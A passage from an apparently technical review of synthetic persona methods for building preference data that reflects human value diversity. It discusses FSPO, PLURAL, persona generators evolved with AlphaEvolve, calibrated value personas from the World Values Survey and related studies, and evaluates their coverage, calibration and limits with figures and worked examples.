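In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) generated more than a million synthetic pairs to train a model that adapts to a user after seeing a few of their choices. For general questions, they used 1,500 personas and had a model list several viewpoints on each question, then write a response for each viewpoint. For a question about learning to cook, one response might recommend videos, another a recipe book and another a class. The average similarity of the responses' embeddings was 0.94 when a small Llama model sampled at temperature 1 without viewpoints, 0.78 when it used viewpoints, and 0.71 when several models used viewpoints.

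Singh and colleagues also made the personas more decisive. When a description didn't settle which response the persona would prefer, GPT-4o picked one at random and added a detail to the description that would lead to the same choice next time. Before this step, the choices were about as uncertain as if a persona picked the same response 66 percent of the time. Afterwards, the equivalent figure was 97 percent.

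Singh and colleagues argue that the random choices reduce stereotyping because they can produce any combination of preferences. That should improve support coverage, but it harms density match. If 5 percent of the people who fit a description prefer the second response, a coin toss gives that preference to about half the personas. The researchers also regenerated data when personas disagreed too much, because a model learns more easily from users who have something in common. The amount of disagreement in the dataset is therefore a design choice, not an estimate of how much people disagree.

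Fifty real people then tried the trained model. Each chose between two responses to each of nine questions, and the model used those choices to tailor its answers to eleven more. Participants preferred its answers to the original model's 68 percent of the time, and to those of a model trained on the dataset's varied responses without adapting to the user 72 percent of the time. With simulated users, the method had won 83 to 90 percent of comparisons against the original model, so the benefit was real but smaller than in simulation.

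It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from adapting to each person. In the simulated tests, a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences beat the original model 72 percent of the time without any information about the user. Showing some participants responses adapted to someone else's choices would separate the effect of personalization from that of general preference training.

The study also provides little evidence about values, because Singh and colleagues deliberately left out value questions and asked about things like films and travel. But they separately applied their method to the real choices in PRISM, many of which concern values. It predicted 82.8 percent of the held-out choices, compared with 61.7 percent for a method that pools everyone's preferences. A person's earlier choices therefore seem to predict their later ones well. *SynthesizeMe!* (2025) uses this to have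 a model write a persona from a real user's choices. These personas matched what the users had said they wanted from a chatbot more often than randomly paired personas did.

### Preference pairs written from survey answers

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used recorded values instead of invented ones in *PLURAL*. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the joint file of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, matching each country's population on sex, age and education. They kept 41 groups of questions about how people should act or what is worth pursuing, and dropped 18 others, such as those on whether elections are fair or how often the respondent attends religious services.

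For each respondent and group of questions, a model receives the person's demographics and answers, then writes five everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma comes with a preferred response that fits the person's answers and another that argues for a contrasting position. Someone who rated family far above work might get the question about the job abroad, with advice to stay as the preferred response. This method should produce 410,000 pairs, although Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000.

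Both responses take a side, so different people could plausibly prefer either one, which is an improvement on PERSONA. But a model inferred the respondents' choices from their survey answers, and the respondents never chose between the responses themselves. Someone who rates family very highly might still want to hear that they should go. Agarwal and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found 98 percent faithful to the survey answers. They checked whether the pairs matched the direction of those answers, not what the respondents would have chosen.

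Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether differences between countries survived in the generated responses, using respondents from Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. A simple statistical model identified a respondent's country correctly 89.4 percent of the time from the survey answers and 78.0 percent from the generated responses, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Much of the national pattern therefore survived, though local details in the text may have helped the model identify the country.

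The distances between respondents within each country also had nearly the same distribution before and after generation. However, the researchers first divided each distance by the average for its dataset. The result would have been the same if generation had halved every difference between respondents, so this test can't rule out flattening.

A comparison with Persona Hub gives clearer evidence that the survey answers help. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 5,000 pairs for India from each source and measured its distance from India's profile in GLOBE, a study of nine cultural dimensions among managers in 62 societies. The Persona Hub pairs reduced the distance by 7.0 percent and the survey-based pairs by 18.1 percent. Training on all the Indian pairs reduced it by 27.7 percent.

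Training nevertheless lost most of the differences between countries. The five national models differed from each other only 18 percent as much as the countries do. Training only on the preferred responses kept up to 30 percent of the differences, so the training method accounts for part of the loss. Even the best model for India was 0.94 points from India's profile on a seven-point scale, while the five countries are on average 0.49 points apart. As in the comparisons with the World Values Survey, the models were farther from people than the countries were from each other.

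Agarwal and colleagues asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two responses was more typical of their country's values. Participants chose the trained models' responses over the original model's in 66 percent of comparisons, although the result for Brazil alone could be chance. In India and Brazil, the trained models won 57 percent of comparisons with models trained on Community Alignment, which isn't clearly better than chance. The researchers asked about the country's values because their sample was too small and unrepresentative to measure national preferences directly. Participants know their own countries much better than a stranger knows a persona, but they were still describing other people. The researchers also asked which response fitted the participants' own values, but didn't analyse those answers.

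### When both responses express the same values

Preference pairs can teach a model about values only if the two responses differ in values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how models' positions on 11 topics change during training. They asked the models each of 550 questions based on PRISM five times and had GPT-4o label the responses as supporting, opposing or neutral.

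The models' positions mostly formed during training on example answers. Preference training changed them much less on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback, where a model judged the responses, and HH-RLHF, where people did, although one method raised support for climate action by 27 percentage points. In most pairs from both datasets, the preferred and rejected responses took nearly the same position and differed mainly in length, tone or style.

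Bhatia and colleagues then created a deliberate contrast. For 9,453 prompts, a model wrote one response that supported a position and one that opposed it. In one version of the dataset the supporting response was always the preferred one, and in the other version it was always the opposing one. They trained models with three common methods: PPO, which uses a separate reward model, and DPO and SimPO, which learn directly from the pairs. For a Llama model with three billion parameters, the share of responses on the preferred side changed by the following number of percentage points:

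| Method | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +53 | +46 | +84 | +90 |
| SimPO | +15 | +2 | +43 | 0 |
| PPO | 0 | +8 | −1 | +1 |

With DPO, the same model could be trained to take either side of the abortion debate. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the weaker effects of the other methods to the formulas those methods use. PPO, for example, penalises a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. But they also trained with DPO at a learning rate 20 times higher, which makes much larger adjustments at each step and may explain part of the difference.

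A model can learn values from pairs that contrast clearly, but the contrast doesn't make those values representative. These datasets gave every prompt on a topic the same winning side, so they taught the model one position. To teach it how people disagree, the labels would have to favour each side as often as people do. PERSONA's pairs might instead have too little contrast. GPT-4 was instructed to keep its rewrites subtle, so some may differ little in values from the original answer.

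### Correcting machine judgements with human ones

A smaller set of human judgements can correct a model's average error on a large set of pairs it has already judged. Suppose the model prefers response A in 95 percent of 10,000 similar pairs. People judge 500 pairs of the same kind and prefer A in 70 percent of them, while the model prefers A in 95 percent of those 500. The model's error is 25 percentage points, and subtracting it from the model's result for the large set gives 70 percent.

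Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to training. A model in training has a loss, a number that is higher the worse the model fits the preference labels. The corrected version is

corrected loss = loss on all machine labels − average of w × (loss with machine label − loss with human label)

where the average covers the pairs that people judged, and w is a weight. The weights are necessary when people judged a different mix of responses. If traditional responses make up 4 percent of the machine-judged set but only 1 percent of the human-judged set, a pair containing one of them counts about four times.

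In Xia and colleagues' error bound, the number of human judgements the correction needs for a given accuracy is proportional to how often the machine judge disagrees with people. Correcting a judge that disagrees 40 percent of the time therefore takes four times as many human judgements as correcting one that disagrees 10 percent of the time.

In their main tests, Xia and colleagues reversed 40 percent of the labels at random and then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. On a summarising task, a model trained on the uncorrected mixture beat the reference summaries 65 percent of the time. The corrected method reached 79 percent, close to the 80 percent of a model trained entirely on correct labels. These errors were random, whereas a judge that favours secular advice errs the same way each time. The correction should work for consistent errors too, and it helped in a more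 realistic test where a small model was the biased judge. However, that test used a larger model's judgments in place of people's, and none of the tests concerned values.

The method also assumes one human preference for each pair, expressed as the probability that a person prefers the first response. If a machine judge understated the size of a minority, the correction can restore it, but can't identify who belongs to that minority. If most of the human judges are young men, the method corrects the data towards the preferences of young men. Applying the correction separately to each group would preserve group differences, but each group would need enough of its own human judgements.

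The method cannot account for responses that nobody offered. Xia and colleagues assume that every response that matters has a reasonable chance of appearing in the human-judged data. If traditional responses appear only in the machine-judged set, their weight is 4 percent divided by zero, the same problem as reweighting a persona set that lacks a whole group. If they appear in neither set, the formula omits them entirely, so someone has to add them before the judging begins.

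## Persona generators optimised for breadth

A developer can search automatically for a way of writing personas that makes them as different from each other as possible, instead of taking them from an existing collection. Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this, and their personas gave more varied questionnaire answers than personas from existing methods did. But they covered only 62.9 percent of the human distribution, which is too little for the plan to get the range right first and correct the proportions later.

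### How the search works

The procedure starts with a short description of a setting, such as elderly people in a Japanese village in 2010. A language model expands the description and chooses two or three axes on which people there might differ. For the village, these were community cohesion, adoption of technology and adherence to tradition. The model then writes a questionnaire of roughly ten statements to agree or disagree with, each tied to one axis. Paglieri and colleagues made 50 such questionnaires, on subjects from plant-based diets in India to Roman reactions to the murder of Julius Caesar. They used 30 for training, 10 for validation and 10 for the final test.

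The persona generator is a program that takes the setting and the axes and produces 25 personas. It first works through the whole group, giving each persona a position on every axis, and then expands each persona's positions into a full description. A model answers the questionnaire as each persona, and the answers give that persona a score on each axis. The 25 personas thus become 25 points in a two- or three-dimensional space.

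AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection, then searches for a better generator. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes changes to the code, and AlphaEvolve keeps the programs whose personas are most spread out. Ten groups of programs evolve separately for 500 rounds, except that about every 100 rounds, copies from the best groups replace the worst groups.

After the first of these replacements, all the surviving programs took the personas' positions from a quasi-random sequence, a list of numbers that fill a space evenly. This avoids mode collapse at the first step, because the language model no longer decides which combinations of traits appear. Programs that described how a persona thinks and reacts did better than those that gave personas formative memories, which soon died out.

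### Six measures of breadth

The search rewarded programs on six measures:

| Measure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the space of possible answers that lies near at least one persona |
| Convex hull volume | Size of the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the personas |
| Average distance | How far apart two personas are on average |
| Minimum distance | Gap between the two most similar personas |
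| Dispersion | Radius of the largest empty area (lower is better) |
| KL divergence | How much the personas' distribution differs from an even spread (lower is better) |

For coverage, "near" means within the distance at which an evenly spread set of the same size would cover about 99 percent of the space. Using several measures makes it harder for a program to score well without producing a broad set of personas. For example, a few extreme personas can produce a large hull volume while leaving the middle empty.

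None of the six measures uses data from people. An accurate sample of humanity would score badly on most of them, because people's values cluster. For instance, most people value benevolence highly and power little, and very few do the reverse. A high score therefore shows that the personas cover the possible answers, not how well they cover the answers people actually give.

### Results on new questionnaires

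On the ten test questionnaires, the best generator's coverage was 0.82. It was 0.73 for personas drawn from Nemotron-Personas and 0.65 for a prompt that simply asked for diversity. Paglieri and colleagues give no error bars, because repeating the runs would have cost too much. They also tried 100 personas per questionnaire:

| 100 personas from | Coverage | Hull volume | Average distance | KL divergence |
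|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best evolved generator | 0.59 | 0.68 | 3.07 | 26.8 |
| Prompt asking for diversity | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.35 | 20.7 |
| Generator of formative memories | 0.42 | 0.16 | 1.54 | 27.9 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 35.6 |
| Names only | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 41.2 |

Paglieri and colleagues report that the order of the methods stayed the same, but Nemotron-Personas fell from second to fourth. This is likely because the distance that counts as "near" shrinks as the number of personas grows. With two axes, quadrupling the number of personas roughly halves that distance. At 25 personas, a cluster in the middle of the space can still count as near most of it. The stricter test at 100 shows how narrow the Nemotron personas' answers were.

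The evolved generator also scored worse than the diversity prompt on KL divergence, so its personas were less evenly spread. They may be crowded towards the extremes, which increases both the hull volume and the average distance. If the distances are in points on a five-point answer scale, a uniform spread would average about 2.1 with two axes and 2.6 with three, while the evolved personas averaged 3.07. A dataset built from them would then have many people with strong views and too few with moderate ones, even compared with a uniform spread.

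### Personas that state their own scores

One of the evolved personas is Elias, a former union electrician who lost his work to automation. The questionnaire he answers measures how threatening people find artificial general intelligence (AGI), and his description includes the sentence "My AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91". A model that reads this can answer the threat questions by turning the number into "strongly agree".

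The search encouraged such shortcuts, since Gemini was instructed to include opinions related to the axes in each description, "to ensure they are measurable by questionnaire". The generator also receives the axes of the test questionnaires in advance, so only the topics are new to it. The results show that it can place personas along any axes it is given, but not that the personas would differ realistically on questions nobody had specified. In the main runs, the same model wrote the descriptions and answered as the personas, which may have made the descriptions easier for it to follow than for another model.

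Stating a persona's position can also make its other answers too predictable. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey in 28 countries. The descriptions included answers to Schwartz's value items. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each persona. The facts in the descriptions explained 19 percent of the variance in the real people's answers, and 2.4 to 3.2 times as much in the models' answers.

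The models relied especially on values. Values accounted for about a third of what the descriptions could predict about people's answers, compared with more than half for Gemini's answers and about 70 percent for GPT-5-mini's. Asking the same persona again didn't restore the missing individuality, since the variation between repeated answers was only 12 percent of the variation among people that the descriptions left unexplained. A persona described as 0.9 on tradition would therefore probably answer most other questions as a typical traditionalist, although many real traditionalists would not.

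Paglieri and colleagues also tested what the personas do outside questionnaires by having them tell a joke or argue with another persona after a car crash. The ordinary personas stayed polite even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car, while some of the evolved ones had real arguments. This is encouraging for preference data, since a persona that is always agreeable may accept any reasonable response. But the programs that improved on questionnaires didn't clearly keep improving on these tasks, and none of the personas had to choose between two responses.

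### Comparison with 1,000 people

The most relevant test compared the personas with 1,000 people's answers to a personality questionnaire. The evolved personas covered 62.9 percent of the human distribution, against 51.5 percent for the baseline. Of the evolved personas, 98 percent fell inside the human range, so the added breadth didn't come from personas unlike anyone in the sample. The realism ratings are weaker evidence because they came from a second language model, which could share the generator's stereotypes.

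The remaining 37.1 percent of the human distribution is a serious problem for correcting the proportions afterwards, because weighting can't represent people whom no persona resembles.

The gap is more serious if the people missed have unusual combinations of traits that the model can't portray, because more personas from the same generator may then add little. Generating more personas should help if the people missed are ordinary ones near the middle of the distribution. Scoring a human sample of the same size would show how much of the gap comes from the generator rather than the sample size.

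The test also provides little evidence about values, since the public persona sets that matched people best on personality didn't match them best on values. The human answers came from an online test site, whose visitors are not a representative sample of any population. *Big 5 Personality Factor data collected online* describes one dataset of this kind, collected around 2012 from people who took an interactive test and agreed to let their answers be used in research. The personality test also resembled the procedure's own questionnaires, since the model that wrote them had a standard personality inventory as a template.

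### What resampling would need

Even if a set of personas covers the full range of human values, a developer can resample it to match a real population only on traits that someone has measured. If those traits are ambition and closeness to family, the developer can correct how many personas put family first, but not how religious those personas are. When Hu and colleagues fitted their personas to one personality test, the match on other questionnaires improved only slightly.

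Each region of the space also needs enough personas. Dividing three axes into five levels each gives 125 regions, so 25 personas leave at least 100 empty, and 100 leave at least 25 empty. Covering ten values would be far harder, because ten axes divided the same way give nearly 10 million regions.

An evenly spread set also has too few personas in the middle, where most people are. Suppose half of people are at the middle level of each axis, 20 percent at each neighbouring level and 5 percent at each end. If the three axes are independent, 100 evenly spread personas, weighted to match the population, would provide only as much information as about 21 drawn in the right proportions. A generator that favours the extremes would do worse. A generator that can easily produce thousands of personas could make up for this loss, but the personas within each region would still have to differ from each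 other.

Personas based on real people's writing may fill some regions better than personas from a model asked for variety. Hu and colleagues plotted several public persona sets by extraversion and emotional stability and found few personas at the low end of either trait. Their own pool, which a model wrote from real social media posts, reached those areas after reselection. Larger selections also matched people better. With one model, the average distance per trait fell from 0.19 for 1,000 personas to 0.15 for 10,000.

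The weights have to come from human data. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, sorted NVIDIA's million personas for South Korea into 204 groups by sex, age and province. This was an unusually easy case because no group was empty and official statistics gave each group's size in the population, so Song and Hong could correct the proportions without extreme weights.

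Even there, the result depended on the choice of reference statistics. The total variation distance was 1.81 percentage points from the April 2026 resident register, but only 0.56 points from the 2024 census of Korean nationals. For values, there is no official count to compare against.

Weighting also doesn't correct errors within each group. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic error.

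For preference data, the evolved generator is therefore better seen as a way to add personas from regions that other sets miss. Paglieri and colleagues say that synthetic personas should complement human participants, not replace them.

### Later tests

No one appears to have published a test of these generators on Schwartz's questionnaires or the World Values Survey (WVS). *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a similar method, which uses a search to improve a program that generates personas. The program switches behavioural traits on or off for each persona, then expands the result into a long description. The method is meant for testing AI agents with more realistic simulated users, so the paper doesn't show whether the personas' values resemble people's.

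Kumagae and Kaneko ran the closest test on a value survey. Even with 10,000 simulated people per group, their models left some American WVS respondents without a close match. They used demographic personas, so a generator that deliberately places people along value axes might do better. Simpler ways of adding variety didn't help much. Changing the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 moved the coverage gap by at most 0.033, and having the models reason for longer made the simulated respondents cluster more closely around typical people.

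The same measure would work well for an evolved generator. Researchers could give the generator a few of Schwartz's values as axes and test the personas on the others, so that the personas can't just repeat their stated scores.

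## Personas copied from real survey respondents

A developer can copy a persona's values from a real survey respondent instead of inventing them. The personas then have the same mix of values as the respondents, at least on the questions used to write them. Axel Abels and colleagues tested this with the World Values Survey (WVS) in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. Their personas predicted national averages better than country labels or demographic descriptions did, but the simulated answers varied less than people's. Other studies of copied personas suggest that restoring the variety on each question doesn't make the personas match individual respondents.

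### From ten answers to a persona

Each persona restates one WVS respondent's answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. A language model wrote a sentence beginning with "You" for every possible answer, and a persona consists of the ten sentences that match the respondent's answers. Another model then answered, as each persona, 35 other WVS questions on subjects such as work, confidence in the police, income equality, divorce and military rule. Abels and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave to every answer, then averaged them across each country's personas.

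The test covered Colombia, Ghana, Iceland, Japan, Jordan, Moldova, Puerto Rico, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. All except the United Kingdom lie on the outer edge of the map, so a method that pulls every country towards the middle will do badly on them. The United Kingdom represents the Western countries that models usually imitate well. The test used twelve models from the GPT-5.4, Gemini, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3 families.

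For comparison, the same models answered as a typical human, as a typical person from the named country, and as personas with demographic traits such as age and education. When Gemma-4-31B answered as a typical human, its answers placed it among the Catholic European countries on the map. Naming a country moved its average position only part of the way towards that country, although country labels can also exaggerate the differences between countries' answers.

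The researchers measured error as the difference between the simulated and real national averages, divided by the length of the scale. If people average 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10 and the model predicts 6.4, the error is 0.9/9, or 0.10. Value personas had the smallest error for most combinations of model and country. They helped most in places such as Ghana, where the other prompts did worst. The other prompts already did fairly well for the United Kingdom, so the difference in error between well-represented and poorly represented countries narrowed considerably.

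Individual value statements didn't help in every country. The one about national goals, such as order or free speech, improved the predictions a lot for Japan and Sweden but made them worse for Colombia and Puerto Rico. The statements worked better when the model that wrote them had instructions to block further inferences, for example so that a persona who disapproves of homosexuality doesn't become conservative about everything. Replacing the statements with the raw questions and answers increased the error.

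### Widening the spread without moving the average

Answers from value personas varied more than answers from country labels, but still much less than people's. Raising the temperature would spread them out, but it also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues correct for this with

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β r_k)

where p_k is the original probability of answer k, r_k is that answer's number on the scale, and q_k is the new probability. A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution. The second factor tilts it back towards one end, with β set so that the average stays where it was.

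Suppose a persona would give the answers 1 to 5 with the probabilities in the first column below. With T = 2, the correction needs a β of about 0.25:

| Answer | Original | Temperature alone | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 10.5% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 15.0% | 20.3% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 40.6% | 42.6% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 23.4% | 31.6% |
| Average | 3.94 | 3.66 | 3.94 |
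| Variance | 0.60 | 1.22 | 0.98 |

The researchers chose T for each question using people's answers to all the other questions. The correction brought the spread of answers much closer to the human spread and, by design, left the national averages unchanged.

The correction can also fail. Suppose a persona answers 1, 2 and 3 on a three-point scale with probabilities of 5, 15 and 80 percent. With T = 2, the correction changes these to 4.4, 16.2 and 79.4 percent. The average is still 2.75, but the variance falls slightly, from 0.288 to 0.276. On a three-point scale with a fixed average, the spread depends only on the product of the two end probabilities divided by the square of the middle one. The tilt does not change this ratio, but a T above 1 moves it towards 1. Here T = 2 lowers it from 1.78 to 1.33. A lower ratio means a smaller spread, so no temperature above 1 could widen this distribution.

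The correction has no effect on a preference pair, because with only two options the average already determines both probabilities. If a persona picks response A 95 percent of the time and the people it represents pick A 70 percent of the time, the corrected figure is still 95 percent. The formula also does not suit a choice among four candidate responses, because they have no natural order and therefore no meaningful average.

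Even on a survey scale, the formula adds only randomness to each persona's answers. It keeps each persona's average the same, so it adds no lasting differences between personas. The added randomness also weakens correlations between questions. For example, if answers to two questions correlate at 0.60 across personas, raising the variance of both by half lowers the correlation to 0.40 when the model answers each question separately. That could be an improvement, since simulated people's attitudes are often too closely correlated, but the formula doesn't adjust the correlations to match those among real people.

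### What copied values show about coverage

In this method, the spread of values comes from the survey. The results therefore show that models can use values they are given, but not that they would cover the human range unaided. The personas also have the same gaps as the survey, including any group too rare to appear in a national sample, and a developer can't make such personas for a population nobody has surveyed.

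The test questions come from the same survey as the personas, and some are close to what the personas already include. If a persona includes how important God is to the respondent, it is easy to guess how important religion is to them. Questions about signing petitions and joining boycotts are also close, as are questions about abortion and divorce. If a respondent tends to choose the ends of every scale, that habit will appear in both the persona and the test answers. Close matches can't fully explain why value personas beat country labels, because they do so on most of the questions. But a test with a different survey, or with people's choices between chatbot responses, would be more convincing.

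The main measure is also a national average, so individual errors can cancel out. If half of a country's personas answered a point too high and the other half a point too low, the measured error would be zero. Abels and colleagues accept that their results don't imply accurate predictions for individuals. They didn't produce any preference pairs, so the study doesn't show whether a persona with a real person's values would make the same choices as that person.

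### Personas that determine too much

Suchecki and Florès checked copied personas against the individuals behind them. Their descriptions of European respondents were fuller than those of Abels and colleagues, with the country, nine facts about the person's life and 21 answers on Schwartz's values. The table splits the variation in the answers to their 15 attitude questions into the part that a statistical model could predict from the persona and the part it couldn't. In the first three rows, 1 is the total variation among the real respondents:

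| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Everything else | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Effective dimensions, out of 15 | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Gemini's answers varied 87 percent as much as people's, so measuring only the total spread would show a modest shortfall. But the persona descriptions accounted for most of the variation in Gemini's answers and less than half of the variation in people's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination.

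If a developer widened the spread of Gemini's answers until their total variation matched people's, without changing any persona's average answer, the persona would still account for about 62 percent of the variation, compared with 19 percent among people. On some questions, widening the spread would be the wrong correction. When asked whether obedience is among the most important things for children to learn, both models' personas produced 1.22 times as much predictable variation as the total variation among people, and a correction that preserves each persona's average can't reduce that.

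The last row of the table measures how independent the answers to different questions are, from 1 if they all move together to 15 if they are all unrelated. Simulated people score lower than real people, so a few of a simulated person's answers reveal much more about the rest than a few of a real person's would.

The models relied most on whichever value was closest in meaning to the question. When the question was whether the government should reduce income differences, the item about treating people equally accounted for 67 percent of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers and 48 percent of Gemini's. For people, it accounted for 14 percent, and their country mattered more. This is a reason to be cautious about the results of Abels and colleagues, whose personas contain statements close to several of the test questions.

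As a result, the simulated answers were closer to the typical answer for a profile than to the real respondent's own answers. Their correlation with the respondent's answers was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A simple statistical model given the same information and fitted to other respondents' answers reached 0.44.

Some kinds of people almost disappeared from the models' answers, even though the personas described them. Of the real respondents, 20 percent said they were not at all interested in politics, but the models gave that answer only 0.1 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini chose "quite interested" for 89 percent of the personas and Gemini for 80 percent, compared with 33 percent of real respondents. The personas didn't mention interest in politics, so the models mostly gave their own default answer.

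In an experiment with GPT-5-mini, Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential facts for each question from 1,000 personas. On average, this halved the variation in answers that the persona explained. Without income, health and main activity, the personas' answers about life satisfaction had only about a fifth of their earlier variation. Real people still differ in life satisfaction when a researcher doesn't know their income and health, but the model gave most of these personas nearly the same answer. A developer who wants personas to disagree realistically about a prompt would therefore have to include the facts that matter for it, which is hard for prompts nobody has written yet.

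Careless or inconsistent human answers explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. For noise alone to explain why people are less predictable than GPT-5-mini, it would have to account for more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer. The experiment's prompts were all in English, called each persona a "consumer", and put the values last, just before the question, where they may have had extra influence. Both models are also well behind the strongest ones available in late 2026.

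Wang, Ren and colleagues raise the opposite objection to copied personas in *ExpertIVS*. They argue that putting separate survey answers into a prompt loses the internal coherence of a person's value system. A list of answers doesn't explain how somebody reconciles them. But Suchecki and Florès's models made people too coherent, and a method that further strengthened the links between values could make this problem worse.

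### Whether groups of respondents survive

Researchers often sort survey respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers. A synthetic population that preserved these groups would be useful for preference data because it would show which opinions people tend to hold together. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether personas preserve such groups, using a Dutch panel that surveys the same households repeatedly. They built personas from the answers 500 people gave before 2023 and compared the personas' answers with those the same people gave later.

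The panel has core surveys, which regularly repeat topics such as religion, work and politics, and one-off surveys on particular subjects. In the first test, the models predicted each person's answers to the core surveys from their answers to the one-off surveys. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4. The distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the personas' and people's distributions of answers to each question. Group agreement is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if both sets of answers sort people into identical groups and about 0 if the groups agree only by chance.

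| What the model knew | Exact answers | Distance | Group agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | 0.530 | 0.011 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 | 0.000 |
| Also a written profile based on earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 | 0.000 |
| Also the most relevant earlier answers | 53.1% | 0.306 | 0.000 |

More information brought the answer shares much closer to those of real people, but it barely helped the model predict individuals and didn't recover the groups at all. Gemini 3 Flash had the same problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.133 with one kind of persona, though with a large margin of error.

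In the second test, which predicted the one-off surveys from the core ones, group agreement ranged from 0.04 to 0.32 across the models and personas. Some of this agreement may not come from the personas, because a model given no information about any respondent scored 0.067. People answered different one-off surveys, so the pattern of missing answers could have created similar groups in both datasets. Jia and colleagues also give conflicting figures in their appendix, where the core surveys do better than the one-off ones, but recovery is still weak overall.

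The groups matched better within some topics. When the researchers grouped people only by their answers about family and household, agreement reached 0.6 to 0.7 in some cases, which is unsurprising because the background facts included household composition. Human groups aren't perfectly stable either, so a fair upper limit for the models would be how well the groups match when the same people answer the same questions twice.

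The models were about as accurate for men as for women, and accuracy was similar across ages and household types. They were much less accurate for people who tended to give uncommon answers and on questions that divided people. A developer who checked the personas only by demographic group would miss these errors, which matter most for support coverage. The personas' answer shares were closest to people's on family, on politics and values, and on religion and ethnicity, and furthest on social life, leisure and personality.

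### Steering a model from the inside

Another approach changes the model's internal calculations and leaves the written persona mostly as it is. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, suspected that a persona loses influence as it passes through a model's layers. They had the model answer questions in different roles, such as people of different religions or social classes, and recorded how its internal activity differed between roles. When the model simulated a respondent, they added the differences for that person's traits, plus random noise, to the model's internal activity.

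They tested this on 100 WVS respondents with four open models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the KL divergence from people's answers, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.81 with a persona prompt and 0.40 with this method. The method also beat asking for diversity in the prompt, raising the temperature, and using invented life stories. Its answers were furthest from people's on political questions, followed by questions about personal beliefs.

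Much of the variety came from randomness. Without the noise, Llama's divergence rose to 0.57, and the difference in spread between its answers and people's grew from 0.004 to 0.21. The researchers also assigned each simulated respondent one of five languages at random, then translated the prompt and adjusted the model's activity to match, so a respondent from Kenya might have answered in Russian. Such randomness can make the overall answer shares more realistic, but the differences it adds are unrelated to the person being simulated. The main tests compared answer shares for the whole group, so they can't show whether the right people gave the unusual answers.
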